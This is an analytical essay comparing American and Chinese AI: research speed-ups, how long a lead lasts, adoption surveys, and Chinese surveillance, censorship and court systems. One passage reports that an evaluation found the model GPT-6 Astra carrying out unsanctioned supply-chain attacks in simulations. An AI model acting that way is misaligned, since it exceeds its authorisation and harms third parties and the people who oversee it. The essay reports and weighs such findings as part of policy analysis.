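Recent progress is mixed evidence on whether each model speeds up work on the next by more than the last one did. If so, doubling times should keep shrinking. AISI's estimates for hacking did shrink. For software tasks, however, AISI calculates from the data of METR, a research non-profit, that the doubling time has been a consistent 4.2 months since late 2024, or four months if Mythos Preview is included. Progress on these tasks is very fast but has barely accelerated. Investment in AI has also grown, which could produce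 some acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research.

There is a limit to how much faster coding can help, because coding is only part of research. Suppose it takes half the time of a project and AI makes it ten times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8.

Even if models could write code instantly, AI research would only go twice as fast. Much of the remaining time goes on experiments, which need scarce chips. Anthropic itself argues that better algorithms cannot make up for China's shortage of computing power, since finding them takes computing power too. American laboratories have more chips, but they too would run short if new ideas came fast enough.

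Forecasters expect larger effects later. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These opinions concern a stage that AI has not clearly reached. For now, it is reasonable to believe that AI saves researchers a good deal of time, but the public evidence does not show that the saving compounds from one model to the next.

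### Can followers use the same models?

If AI speeds up AI research, the leader pulls further ahead of its followers only if they benefit less. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories already use American models as research tools, so an American company that sells its best model may be speeding up its rivals' work too. If research doubles in speed on both sides, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower closes it in half the time, so a six-month lead becomes a three-month lead.

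Rival companies have matched advances in hacking quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 30 April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable at hacking and that, unlike Mythos Preview, anyone could already use it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company in any country that builds a good enough general model should therefore get much of this skill without special training.

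GPT-5.5 is American, so it did not reduce the United States' lead. China took longer to reach the same milestone. Moonshot released Kimi K3 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and the model completed the simulated attack once but did not match the reliability of the best American models.

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that no country can hold such a lead for long. He says the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington tightened its chip controls. The better tests support a lead of six to eight months, well above his current figure. Graylin spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China, which may colour his view of the controls. He says in turn that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their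 investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money.

Graylin is more persuasive on secrecy. He argues that a government can guard fissile material, but that securing software and know-how is almost impossible. He cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic's accidental leak of the source code for its programming tool, Claude Code.

Anthropic replies that much of the copying depends on things a government can stop. It cites a prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, and thousands of fraudulent accounts that harvest the outputs of American models. A developer could also prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself. But Anthropic counts revenue among America's main advantages because it helps pay for more chips. A private company that stopped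 selling its best model would lose some of that revenue, so it probably could not do this for long without government funding.

### Comparison with the nuclear monopoly

Graylin compares an American lead in AI with the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted only four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. That monopoly was six to eight times as long as the present lead in AI, yet it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

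Graylin thinks an AI monopoly would be equally hard to use. He argues that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless its holder were willing to launch an untested system in an all-out surprise attack. He expects retaliation would devastate both sides even if such an attack disabled China's infrastructure.

The comparison with atomic bombs understates the case for frontier capability in two ways. First, AI may help engineers design better AI, whereas atomic bombs did not help physicists design better bombs. Second, the United States kept its advantage after the Soviet test ended its monopoly, because it had many more bombs for years afterwards. The equivalent in AI is computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A follower with an equally good model could then run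 far fewer copies of it.

Some believers in a decisive advantage think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might also overcome the threat of retaliation. It might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposing view of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts. Success at hacking an undefended company network is almost no evidence for either view.

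A belief in decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is false. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to become dominant. They doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over data centres that looked harmless, but think the risk would rise if one side could see the other's AI improving itself rapidly.

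The argument also rests on the assumption that the leading country controls its own systems. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach victims through software they rely on, so a government that used such a model against one target might unintentionally attack others too.

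### Turning a breakthrough into security

*How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2026 and reposted by the research institute RAND in December, assumes that a lead is real but short. It argues that private companies and universities will make most of the important discoveries, using commercial models, and that rivals will soon have them too. Washington can therefore gain a lasting advantage only if it turns a discovery into a security capability before rivals have it. The article calls leadership at the frontier "essential but insufficient."

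A government that wants to use this period needs what the article calls a "conversion machine", meaning institutions that can anticipate and assess breakthroughs, then develop and deploy new capabilities before rivals do. In one of the article's examples, two security firms used AI to discover flaws in PHP, the software behind an estimated 70 percent of the world's websites. To benefit from a discovery like that, even a government with the best AI laboratories in the world would still need officials in regular contact with the firms, technical staff who could quickly confirm the flaws and work out who was exposed, and agencies with the money and legal authority to act.

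A country needs such institutions all the more because the state no longer leads AI research. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024 and federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. These figures leave out military research and cover different years, but the imbalance is plain. Officials will often learn of a breakthrough from a company, perhaps at the same time as everyone else.

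Anthropic expects a government that controls a new capability to deploy it in "weeks, not years," but the United States has been slower. Graylin says approving a model for national-security work can take more than 12 months, and reports suggest that Americans planning recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If American models lead China's by six to eight months and approval takes 12, the armed forces would receive a model four to six months after China had built its equal. Graylin says Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays, though he gives no figures.

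Halving the approval time would therefore give American forces about as much extra time with a new model as doubling the country's lead. Anthropic emphasizes model intelligence, but it accepts that China could overcome having weaker models by deploying near-frontier systems faster and more effectively.

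## Which country puts AI to more use?

Many observers believe China already makes up for its weaker models by deploying them better. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China "may already be years ahead" at putting AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who specialises in China, has made a similar claim.

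Much of the support for this claim comes from Chinese plans and announcements, which are poor evidence of what people do with AI afterwards. Surveys of use are better evidence, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### The AI Plus plan

Observers most often cite the AI Plus plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published on 26 August 2025. The plan aims to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals include using AI in crop breeding and elder care, and giving course credit to students who contribute to open-source software.

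China's State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The smart devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The original Chinese wording is looser, covering "applications such as" these devices and agents. The percentages could refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, notes that Beijing has given no guidance on how to measure penetration.

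Readers have interpreted the figure differently. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, took it to mean adoption within the six fields. The newsletter Geopolitechs took it as a share of China's people. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he says he asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, and got a variety of answers.

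Whether China meets the target could depend on the unit used to measure it. If the unit is phones, China could reach 70 percent because people replace old handsets, even if most of them never open the AI assistant. If the unit is companies that run AI agents, 70 percent by 2027 looks close to impossible. China Electronics News reported that several ministries introduced standards in 2026 that define an AI device and grade its intelligence. These standards help settle which devices count, but not what total to measure them against.

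Local governments have adopted the 70 percent figure anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's AI Plus plan, sets a target of 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target date, and 80 percent by 2027.

Sheehan thinks the exact unit hardly matters, because targets like these mainly signal to officials and investors what the leadership wants. Officials then compete to respond. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, an economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Sheehan considers many such projects wasteful but believes the 2017 plan and Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign, sped up adoption.

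He doubts that the method will work as well this time, mainly because there is less money. Chinese government revenue fell from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Rebuilding a factory's production process around AI is also much harder than signing a restaurant up for a payment app.

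Sheehan also gives the opposing case. Rich places such as Guangdong still have money, and their factories are close to the companies that develop robots. The plan also gives officials political cover to experiment, and opening public data costs little. On balance, he sides with the sceptics about the plan, though he rejects Ding's view that China is generally bad at diffusion.

### Users, headcounts and surveys

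Estimates of actual use disagree as well:

| Measure | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Share of working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Headcount implied by Microsoft's shares | Working-age people who use AI | 150.4 million | 57.9 million |
| Official Chinese count | Users of generative AI | Over 600 million | No equivalent |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents who use AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
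| OpenRouter, mid-September 2026 | Origin of the nine most popular models | 7 | At most 2 |

The first two rows come from the same estimate. CSIS multiplied Microsoft's shares by each country's working-age population, which is roughly 977 million in China and 220 million in the United States:

China: 0.154 × 977 million ≈ 150 million

United States: 0.263 × 220 million ≈ 58 million

An American of working age is therefore about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as a Chinese person of working age, but China has 2.6 times as many users. The number of users matters to a company that wants a large home market. The share is the better measure for Ding's question of how far a technology has spread through an economy. China has more users mostly because it has more people, and it would still have more than the United States if only 6 percent of its working-age people used AI.

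CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the state's regular survey of internet use, counts 600 million generative AI users in China, four times Microsoft's figure. Children and pensioners account for only part of the difference. Even if a quarter of the 600 million were outside working age, the rest would still be three times Microsoft's figure.

The two counts probably differ in how often someone must use AI to be counted and in which products they cover. Microsoft relies heavily on data from its own software, adjusted for differences between countries, so it may miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. Both sources also have a stake in the results, since Microsoft sells AI and Beijing wants to show that its policies work. Six hundred million users would be more than 40 percent of China's population, well above Microsoft's estimate of the American share, but the comparison means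 little unless Americans are counted the same way.

McKinsey's survey suggests that Greater China and North America use AI about equally. CSIS reports that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China regularly use AI for work, compared with 15 percent in North America, and that 31 and 42 percent, respectively, use it both at work and privately. These figures add up to the totals of 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, so the first pair seems to cover people who use AI only for work. If so, about equal shares of both groups use it at work. The survey dates from March 2025, which is a long time ago for AI.

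Counts of companies measure something different from counts of people. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and counts a corner shop the same as a bank, so the rate can stay low even if most employees of large firms use AI every day. The market-research firm IDC reports that over 60 percent of China's leading companies have begun to bring generative AI into core work such as research and customer service, but this figure is biased in the opposite direction because leading companies are the most likely to do so.

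The OpenRouter figure is a poor measure of AI use inside either country. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its rankings appear in a Foreign Policy article that the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian. A Californian start-up that runs Qwen through OpenRouter adds to China's total, while someone who pays OpenAI directly for ChatGPT is not counted.

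### Cloud services, business software and hospitals

Contrary to the usual claim, the United States leads in using AI and will probably stay ahead, according to another article that Minval carried in Russian, from the November 2026 Foreign Affairs. The article attributes this largely to American companies already being more digital.

Many companies get AI through software they already rent. If a firm keeps its customer records in a cloud service, the supplier can add an AI feature for the firm to switch on. A firm with paper files has to digitise them first. Ding described the gap in cloud use to the Senate. The American market for business software, such as tools for managing customers, is also about ten times the size of China's, according to the article. In a 2022 index of cloud services in 76 countries, the United States came 17th and China was in the bottom half.

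The tenfold difference in spending exaggerates the gap in use. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese firms are unwilling to pay much for software and tend to build their own, which does not show up in sales. Fortune puts China's software market at about a quarter of America's $237 billion. But in-house software is still an obstacle to AI use, since an AI supplier may have to connect its product to a different system at every customer.

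Like Ding, the article also stresses links between universities and business. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many joint academic-industry AI papers as Chinese researchers. In 2023–24, 150 American universities and 38 Chinese ones had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. Ding's figures for 2020–21 were 159 and 29, so China has slowly narrowed the gap.

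The argument that central planning itself holds China back is less convincing. The article warns that officials who follow AI Plus exactly might move money from health care, where AI has proved useful, to the vague goal of global cooperation. But if Sheehan is right about how such plans work, few officials will follow it exactly, because they can choose whichever project suits their district. The article's concern that state support keeps poor products on the market is more plausible, because other firms have little reason to adopt them.

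Hospitals are the best-known case. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese institutions rushed to install its models. Shen reported in *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* that at least 300 hospitals had adopted them by early March, and that a group of Chinese medical researchers was worried about clinical safety and patients' privacy. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a favourable commentary published in a medical journal in April, described uses in diagnosis, administration and research at tertiary hospitals, the top tier of the Chinese system.

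Installing a model is only the first step, however. Many institutions bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek preinstalled. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translated a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone that the market for these machines had cooled. The full-size version of the model was selling badly, and buyers mostly wanted smaller ones.

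Such a machine can keep patient records inside the hospital, which is an advantage. But if nobody connects it to the hospital's other software, a doctor has to type in the details of each case and copy the answer back. According to the Foreign Affairs article, small hospitals that tried DeepSeek also lacked the systems to collect the data it needed. Many Chinese clinics, especially rural ones, still keep records on paper, while 95 percent of American doctors use electronic records.

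This comparison is between China's weakest hospitals and the average American doctor, and the top-tier hospitals that installed DeepSeek early are probably much better equipped. The evidence on the machines is also from 2025. It shows that the first installations were more limited than the headlines suggested, but it reveals little about how Chinese hospitals use AI now.

### Factories

The case for China is strongest in manufacturing. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited in the Foreign Policy article. China also made 12,800 humanoid robots that year, about 90 percent of the world's output. IDC estimated that almost half of Chinese industrial firms had deployed specialised AI models or agents by mid-2025.

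Beijing wants industry to use AI much more. In January 2026 it announced that by 2027 it would create 1,000 industrial AI agents, 500 ways of using them and 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, which CSET provides in English, sets these targets and discusses in unusual detail the use of large models in industries such as aerospace, drugs and semiconductors.

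The robot count is only indirect evidence of how much China uses AI. A robot arm that welds the same seam all day can follow a fixed program. China also has the world's largest manufacturing sector, so it would install the most robots even if its factories were no more automated than anyone else's. Its production of humanoids shows that Chinese companies can build them, but does not yet show how useful they are to customers.

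IDC's estimate is more relevant because it counts AI itself, but a firm might qualify by using one agent in one office. Even so, the Foreign Affairs article's emphasis on cloud services and office software misses much of what Chinese factories do with AI. A small model that checks parts on an assembly line needs cameras and good factory data but no subscription to American-style business software.

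China is therefore probably ahead in factory automation, while the United States is probably ahead in office software and in the share of people who use AI. None of these measures supports the claim that China is years ahead in deployment overall.

### From use to results

More use may bring only modest gains. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity far more than software releases. Programmers may write code faster but still have to test it, fix it and decide whether anyone wants the product. A country could therefore lead in users, agents and lines of code while its companies produced only slightly more.

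The hospital figures need the same caution. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* reports a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of following up with patients. If follow-ups took 5 percent of a hospital's staff time, a 40-fold improvement would save

5% × (1 − 1 ÷ 40) ≈ 4.9%

of that time. This is worth having, but it would not transform the hospital.

A company in Guangdong trained a model on images from smart cameras to improve its quality control, which saves it more than $140,000 a year. This is one of the few Chinese cases with a monetary figure. Thousands of similar savings could add up, but they would take years to appear in national statistics.

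Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, suggests in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that productivity per worker in each industry is a better test than the number of robots deployed. This test would be fairer to both countries because it would not count an unused hospital server or code that never becomes a product. But it is slow, and it cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of new machinery or a change in demand.

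### Adoption in other countries

Chinese models have spread widely abroad. RAND (2026) found that their share of the global language model market rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, mostly because of DeepSeek. Their share passed 20 percent in 11 countries and grew most in developing countries and those with close ties to China. Traffic to American models kept growing over the same period, so many of the new users probably hadn't switched from American models.

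Software developers have moved further towards Chinese models than the public has. According to Brookings, another Washington think tank, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports more than 150,000 derivatives (altered versions that people have uploaded) of Alibaba's Qwen there, compared with 83,000 of Google's models. Developers made about 80 derivatives of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in little more than a month, mostly to make it faster or able to run on weaker servers. Many derivatives may have hardly any users.

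Munga, who works on African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the appeal of Chinese models in Africa to practical needs. A developer who builds on a closed American model pays for each use, depends on the supplier's servers and can alter the model only as far as the supplier allows. The developer can instead download an open-weight model, train it further on a local language and run it without a fee for each use. The developer still pays for computers and electricity, but keeps control of the product.

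Her main example is Sunflower, a language model for Uganda. Its developer built it on Qwen 3 but turned to Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train, need less computing power to run and fit on a phone. The developer could also train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read well. The choice did not depend on which country had the best frontier model.

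The United States has other strengths in Africa. Google has released WAXAL, an open dataset for African speech technology, and a Meta translation project covers more than 50 African languages, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). African governments often work with both the United States and China. In farming, *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* finds that they draw on American start-ups and technical innovation and on Chinese infrastructure, training and applied research.

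It is harder to say what China gains from this. The Foreign Policy article argues that developers who build on Chinese models also absorb Chinese technical approaches, which can then become industry standards. That influence may not last, since the Ugandan developer switched once a better option appeared. Alibaba earns nothing directly from free downloads. Brookings describes the company's plan as giving models away to attract developers and then selling services around them, so the commercial gain depends on whether those developers become paying customers.

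## How do governments use less advanced AI for surveillance and administration?

Surveys of AI use cover people and companies, so they mostly miss police forces, courts and government offices. Yet police were among the first large buyers of AI. Chinese police began installing face-recognition cameras in the 2010s, years before the first useful chatbot, and much of their equipment still does not use frontier models.

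Government surveillance has four steps: sensors and records supply data, software links the data to a person, a rule or a model flags some people as suspicious, and an officer decides what to do about them. How much a better model would help depends on which step it is used for.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented system of this kind is in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where by 2019 the authorities held perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and flags some of them for officers to investigate. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to connect to the platform and reverse-engineered it with the help of a Berlin security company.

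Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a surveillance platform in Xinjiang that collects most of its data by simple means. Its sources include cameras, some with face recognition, and devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones. It also receives data from checkpoints, parcel deliveries, petrol stations and electricity meters. Officials gather much of the rest by hand. From 2014, the region sent 200,000 officials to visit families at home, and the platform's app has fields for details such as a resident's height, blood type and political affiliation.

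Residents need their identity card for many services, so their national identity number links their phone, car and bank account. An ordinary database can look up this number, but AI is useful when a sensor doesn't record it, because AI can match a face to an identity photo or read a car's number plate.

The flagging is cruder than its builders advertised. The state-owned contractor CETC had announced in 2016 that it would build a program to predict terrorism from everyday behaviour. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to apply plain conditional rules, such as:

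if the driver is not the car's registered owner, then investigate the driver.

Other triggers include using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else and staying abroad "too long". The app also lists 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Most of these rules are simple enough to apply with a spreadsheet.

A flag appears on an officer's phone as an "investigative mission." The officer questions the flagged person or their family, may search the person's phone, fills in a form and records whether the person seems suspicious. Some of these people end up in the camps.

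| Step | Example in Xinjiang | AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Checkpoints, meters, home visits | None for most records |
| Link | Identity number, or a face or number plate | Image recognition of the 2010s |
| Flag | The driver does not own the car | None |
| Act | An officer visits and asks questions | None |

The app dates from November 2017, and Human Rights Watch had no password for it and no access to the central system, which may have run more advanced analysis. The platform has probably improved since. But the mass detentions were already under way by November 2017, so the state did not need good AI to carry them out.

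Rules this crude catch huge numbers of innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, that the rules flagged 90 percent of them, and that they wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else. Then

share of flagged people who are planning violence = 900 ÷ (900 + 130,000) ≈ 0.7%.

More than 99 in 100 flags would be wrong, even with rules far more accurate than the real ones probably were. A better model could reduce the false alarms, but the authorities showed little interest in reducing them. Human Rights Watch concluded that catching terrorists was not a central goal of the platform. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), adds that early versions of the platform wrongly labelled some people "high risk" and that police had orders to follow it unquestioningly.

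A government that accepts wrongful detention can tolerate inaccurate AI. False alarms may even help it if it aims to frighten a whole population. One former resident told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or files on their phones counted as unlawful.

The platform was limited mainly by labour and by missing connections to other systems. One official described colleagues who had worked so hard on its alerts that their eyes were "tired and reddened". The form for people the authorities had lost track of included the answer "has left Xinjiang", which would have been unnecessary if the platform had shared data with police systems in the rest of China. The app also scored officers on how well they completed their tasks, so the authorities could use it to supervise their own staff as well as the public.

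### Does face recognition reduce protest?

It is hard to measure what AI adds to political control in Xinjiang, because the state used camps, checkpoints and thousands of extra police there at the same time. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the whole of China. The four economists took 9,267 separate protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database built on news coverage. They matched these events with the software that face-recognition firms registered and with almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with those firms.

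Police bought more face recognition and more high-resolution cameras after unrest. An increase of about 18 incidents in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding area), or one standard deviation, led to roughly 0.7 more face recognition contracts in the next quarter, or 0.2 standard deviations. The average was 1.7 contracts per quarter.

Unrest and purchases could both rise for some third reason, such as a local boom, so the economists used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. On a day when people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm may affect whether people in a given city protest too. The storm doesn't directly affect what the police buy three months later, so unrest that follows the weather works like a natural experiment. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with whether unrest had broken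 out elsewhere that day. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases was nearly twice as large with this method.

Whether the technology works is harder to establish. Cities with a lot of face recognition often bought it because they had a lot of unrest, so a direct comparison would make the technology look useless or worse. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours unrest produces less of it where the police already own more AI. Their basic estimate, with each quantity in standard deviations from its average, is

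effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police stock of AI).

The effect is 0.92 with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation above average. Cameras alone made no clear difference, but cameras combined with face recognition reduced the effect by about 60 percent. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies also made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the reduction occurred only because well-run, modern cities are calmer.

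The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval around the figure of 0.23 runs from almost zero to 0.45, so the true reduction could be negligible or as large as a half. The data on unrest also come from news reports, and a police force that gets better at stopping protests may also get better at stopping reports of them. The economists partly address this concern by showing similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors find them.

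These contracts included face recognition, a field in which Chinese firms were then among the world leaders. *AI-tocracy* is therefore evidence that a mature, specialised technology can help an authoritarian state. A government can have that technology even when its language models are half a year or more behind the leading ones.

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. This seems to conflict with the exhaustion of officials in Xinjiang. The likely explanation is that software saves labour when the police workload stays the same, but authorities in Xinjiang used it to create investigations that nobody would otherwise have carried out.

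The purchases also made the suppliers more capable. Within two years of a first police contract in an area with unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49 percent. Some were for shops and other commercial customers. Government contracts can give a firm money and police data to train its systems on. The economists found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

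That result has weaknesses too. Counting products gives a minor release the same weight as a major one, and the program that sorted products by customer type was only about 72 percent accurate. The boost to face recognition also did not put China ahead in language models, which need different data and far more computing power.

### Censorship and the monitoring of opinion

Police use face recognition to identify people in public squares and language models to help monitor what people write. A study by Ryan and colleagues draws on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements to describe how Chinese censors use AI. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the study.

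A post on a Chinese platform passes through several filters. Keyword lists catch banned phrases. A model then estimates how likely the text, picture or video is to break the rules, and software blocks it, lets it through or sends it to a human reviewer. Ranking algorithms can also make a sensitive post hard to find without deleting it, so its author may never notice.

Chinese law makes each platform responsible for what its users post, which has created a market for content-filtering software. Tencent and Baidu sell their filters to smaller companies. Human reviewers still interpret satire, coded jokes and changes in the party line, which current software handles badly. ASPI looked at more than 100 recent job advertisements for content reviewers and found employers asking for "political acumen" and a sense of which news might become sensitive. More than 3,000 staffing companies supplied such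 workers in 2025, according to Open Technology Fund research that ASPI cites.

A censor can also compensate for a mediocre model by setting it to delete too much. Platforms have reason to do this because a regulator may hold them accountable if a forbidden post spreads, whereas removing a harmless joke only annoys one user. As in Xinjiang, mistakes mostly harm the people being monitored rather than the operator, who therefore has little reason to pay for higher accuracy.

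Minority languages are an exception. Ryan and colleagues report that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, are not good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor opinion in them. Few customers would pay for models with this ability, so the Chinese government is funding its own. A stronger general model might let censors monitor these languages without a special project.

OpenAI's misuse reports offer a different kind of evidence, because they include things officials typed when they thought nobody was watching. But the company has an interest in what it publishes, since it promotes what it calls "democratic AI" to the American government and competes with Chinese developers. It also sees only how people use its own products.

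Governments use less advanced AI for surprisingly mundane surveillance and administrative work. GBH (2025) recalled that in February 2025 OpenAI described a China-linked operation that claimed to send Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. The operation's staff used OpenAI's models to debug code and write sales material. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), some users of accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies wanted help with proposals for large systems to monitor social media. IT Brew (2025) adds that some tried to analyse data taken from social media platforms. OpenAI thought these users were probably acting as individuals, not for their institutions. The likely Chinese users in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) also edited work reports and sought help designing monitoring systems.

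OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to silence critics at home and abroad. According to this person, the campaign involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and the staff forged documents, impersonated American officials and flooded social media companies with false complaints about dissidents. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these descriptions.

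The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the police had gone ahead without it. The wider operation ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers and used ChatGPT for paperwork. The refusal therefore seems to have hindered the police very little, at least in this case.

Better writing might not have helped the campaign much. Across the operations in that report, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were.

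### Hotlines, offices and courts

Much government work consists of reading, sorting and writing, so language models suit it well. When a resident calls a city hotline about a broken street light, someone has to work out which department is responsible, pass the complaint on and draft a reply. A model well behind the frontier can do a lot of this, and a clerk can easily redirect a complaint that goes to the wrong department.

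Local governments, like hospitals, rushed to install DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. That February, Shenzhen's Futian district announced 70 "AI employees" for jobs such as checking document formatting and directing residents' complaints. The district reported large gains in speed and accuracy, but these were its own figures.

In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency issued guidelines to bring some order to the rush to adopt large models in government offices. The guidelines cover public services, social governance, office work and decision support. They treat models as aids to officials, discourage duplicate projects, and direct counties to reuse computing power and models from higher levels of government where possible. The warning against duplication suggests that some offices had installed models without a good reason.

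The same system can serve both administration and policing. In Shanghai's Pudong district, an operations centre called the City Brain tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to waste-disposal violations. A local outlet reported in 2019 that the centre shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police, and Western media reported in 2021 that it had at least 290,000 connected cameras. A 2023 tender for one town in the district specified software to spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gather.

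Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain in February 2025, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in these systems is still at an early stage. They warn that officials and suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate, so some of the advertised abilities may be marketing.

Courts have gone further than most government offices in using AI. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, though it said AI would never make rulings. iFlyTek built Shanghai's 206 System, which combines files from police, prosecutors and courts. The system checks evidence, estimates how dangerous a suspect is and advises on arrest. Two academics who gained access to it found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defence lawyers cannot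 see the data, the method or the accuracy figures.

Shanghai prosecutors also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents and added DeepSeek in March 2025. A prosecutor who disagrees with the software's recommendation to prosecute must explain why and complete an approval form. The prosecutor formally decides, but agreeing with the software takes less work. Like the Xinjiang app, the software is partly meant to control the officials who use it.

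Even if Shanghai published accuracy figures for such a system, high accuracy would be weak evidence that it works well. Chinese courts convict more than 99 percent of defendants, so a program that always output "guilty" would match more than 99 percent of past verdicts but would identify none of the few people whom the police had wrongly accused.

For most of these systems, the public has only the owner's word:

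| System | What officials or suppliers claim | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang police platform | Predicts terrorism | Human Rights Watch found mostly simple rules in the app |
| Police face recognition, nationwide | Prevents crime and disorder | Beraja and colleagues estimated its effect on unrest |
| Shanghai's 206 System | Assesses evidence and danger | Two academics examined its variables |
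| Anhui's case-handling system | Cuts prosecutors' review time by 50–70 percent | ASPI cites no outside check |
| Hangzhou's City Brain | Led police to a fugitive within 17 minutes | ASPI cites only a police newspaper |

Some unproven systems can still do harm. A prison in Guangzhou uses face recognition at roll call to flag inmates who look angry, and a psychologist then intervenes. Software may be bad at judging anger from a face, but flagged inmates face the consequences even when it is wrong.

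### Exports, Russia and Iran

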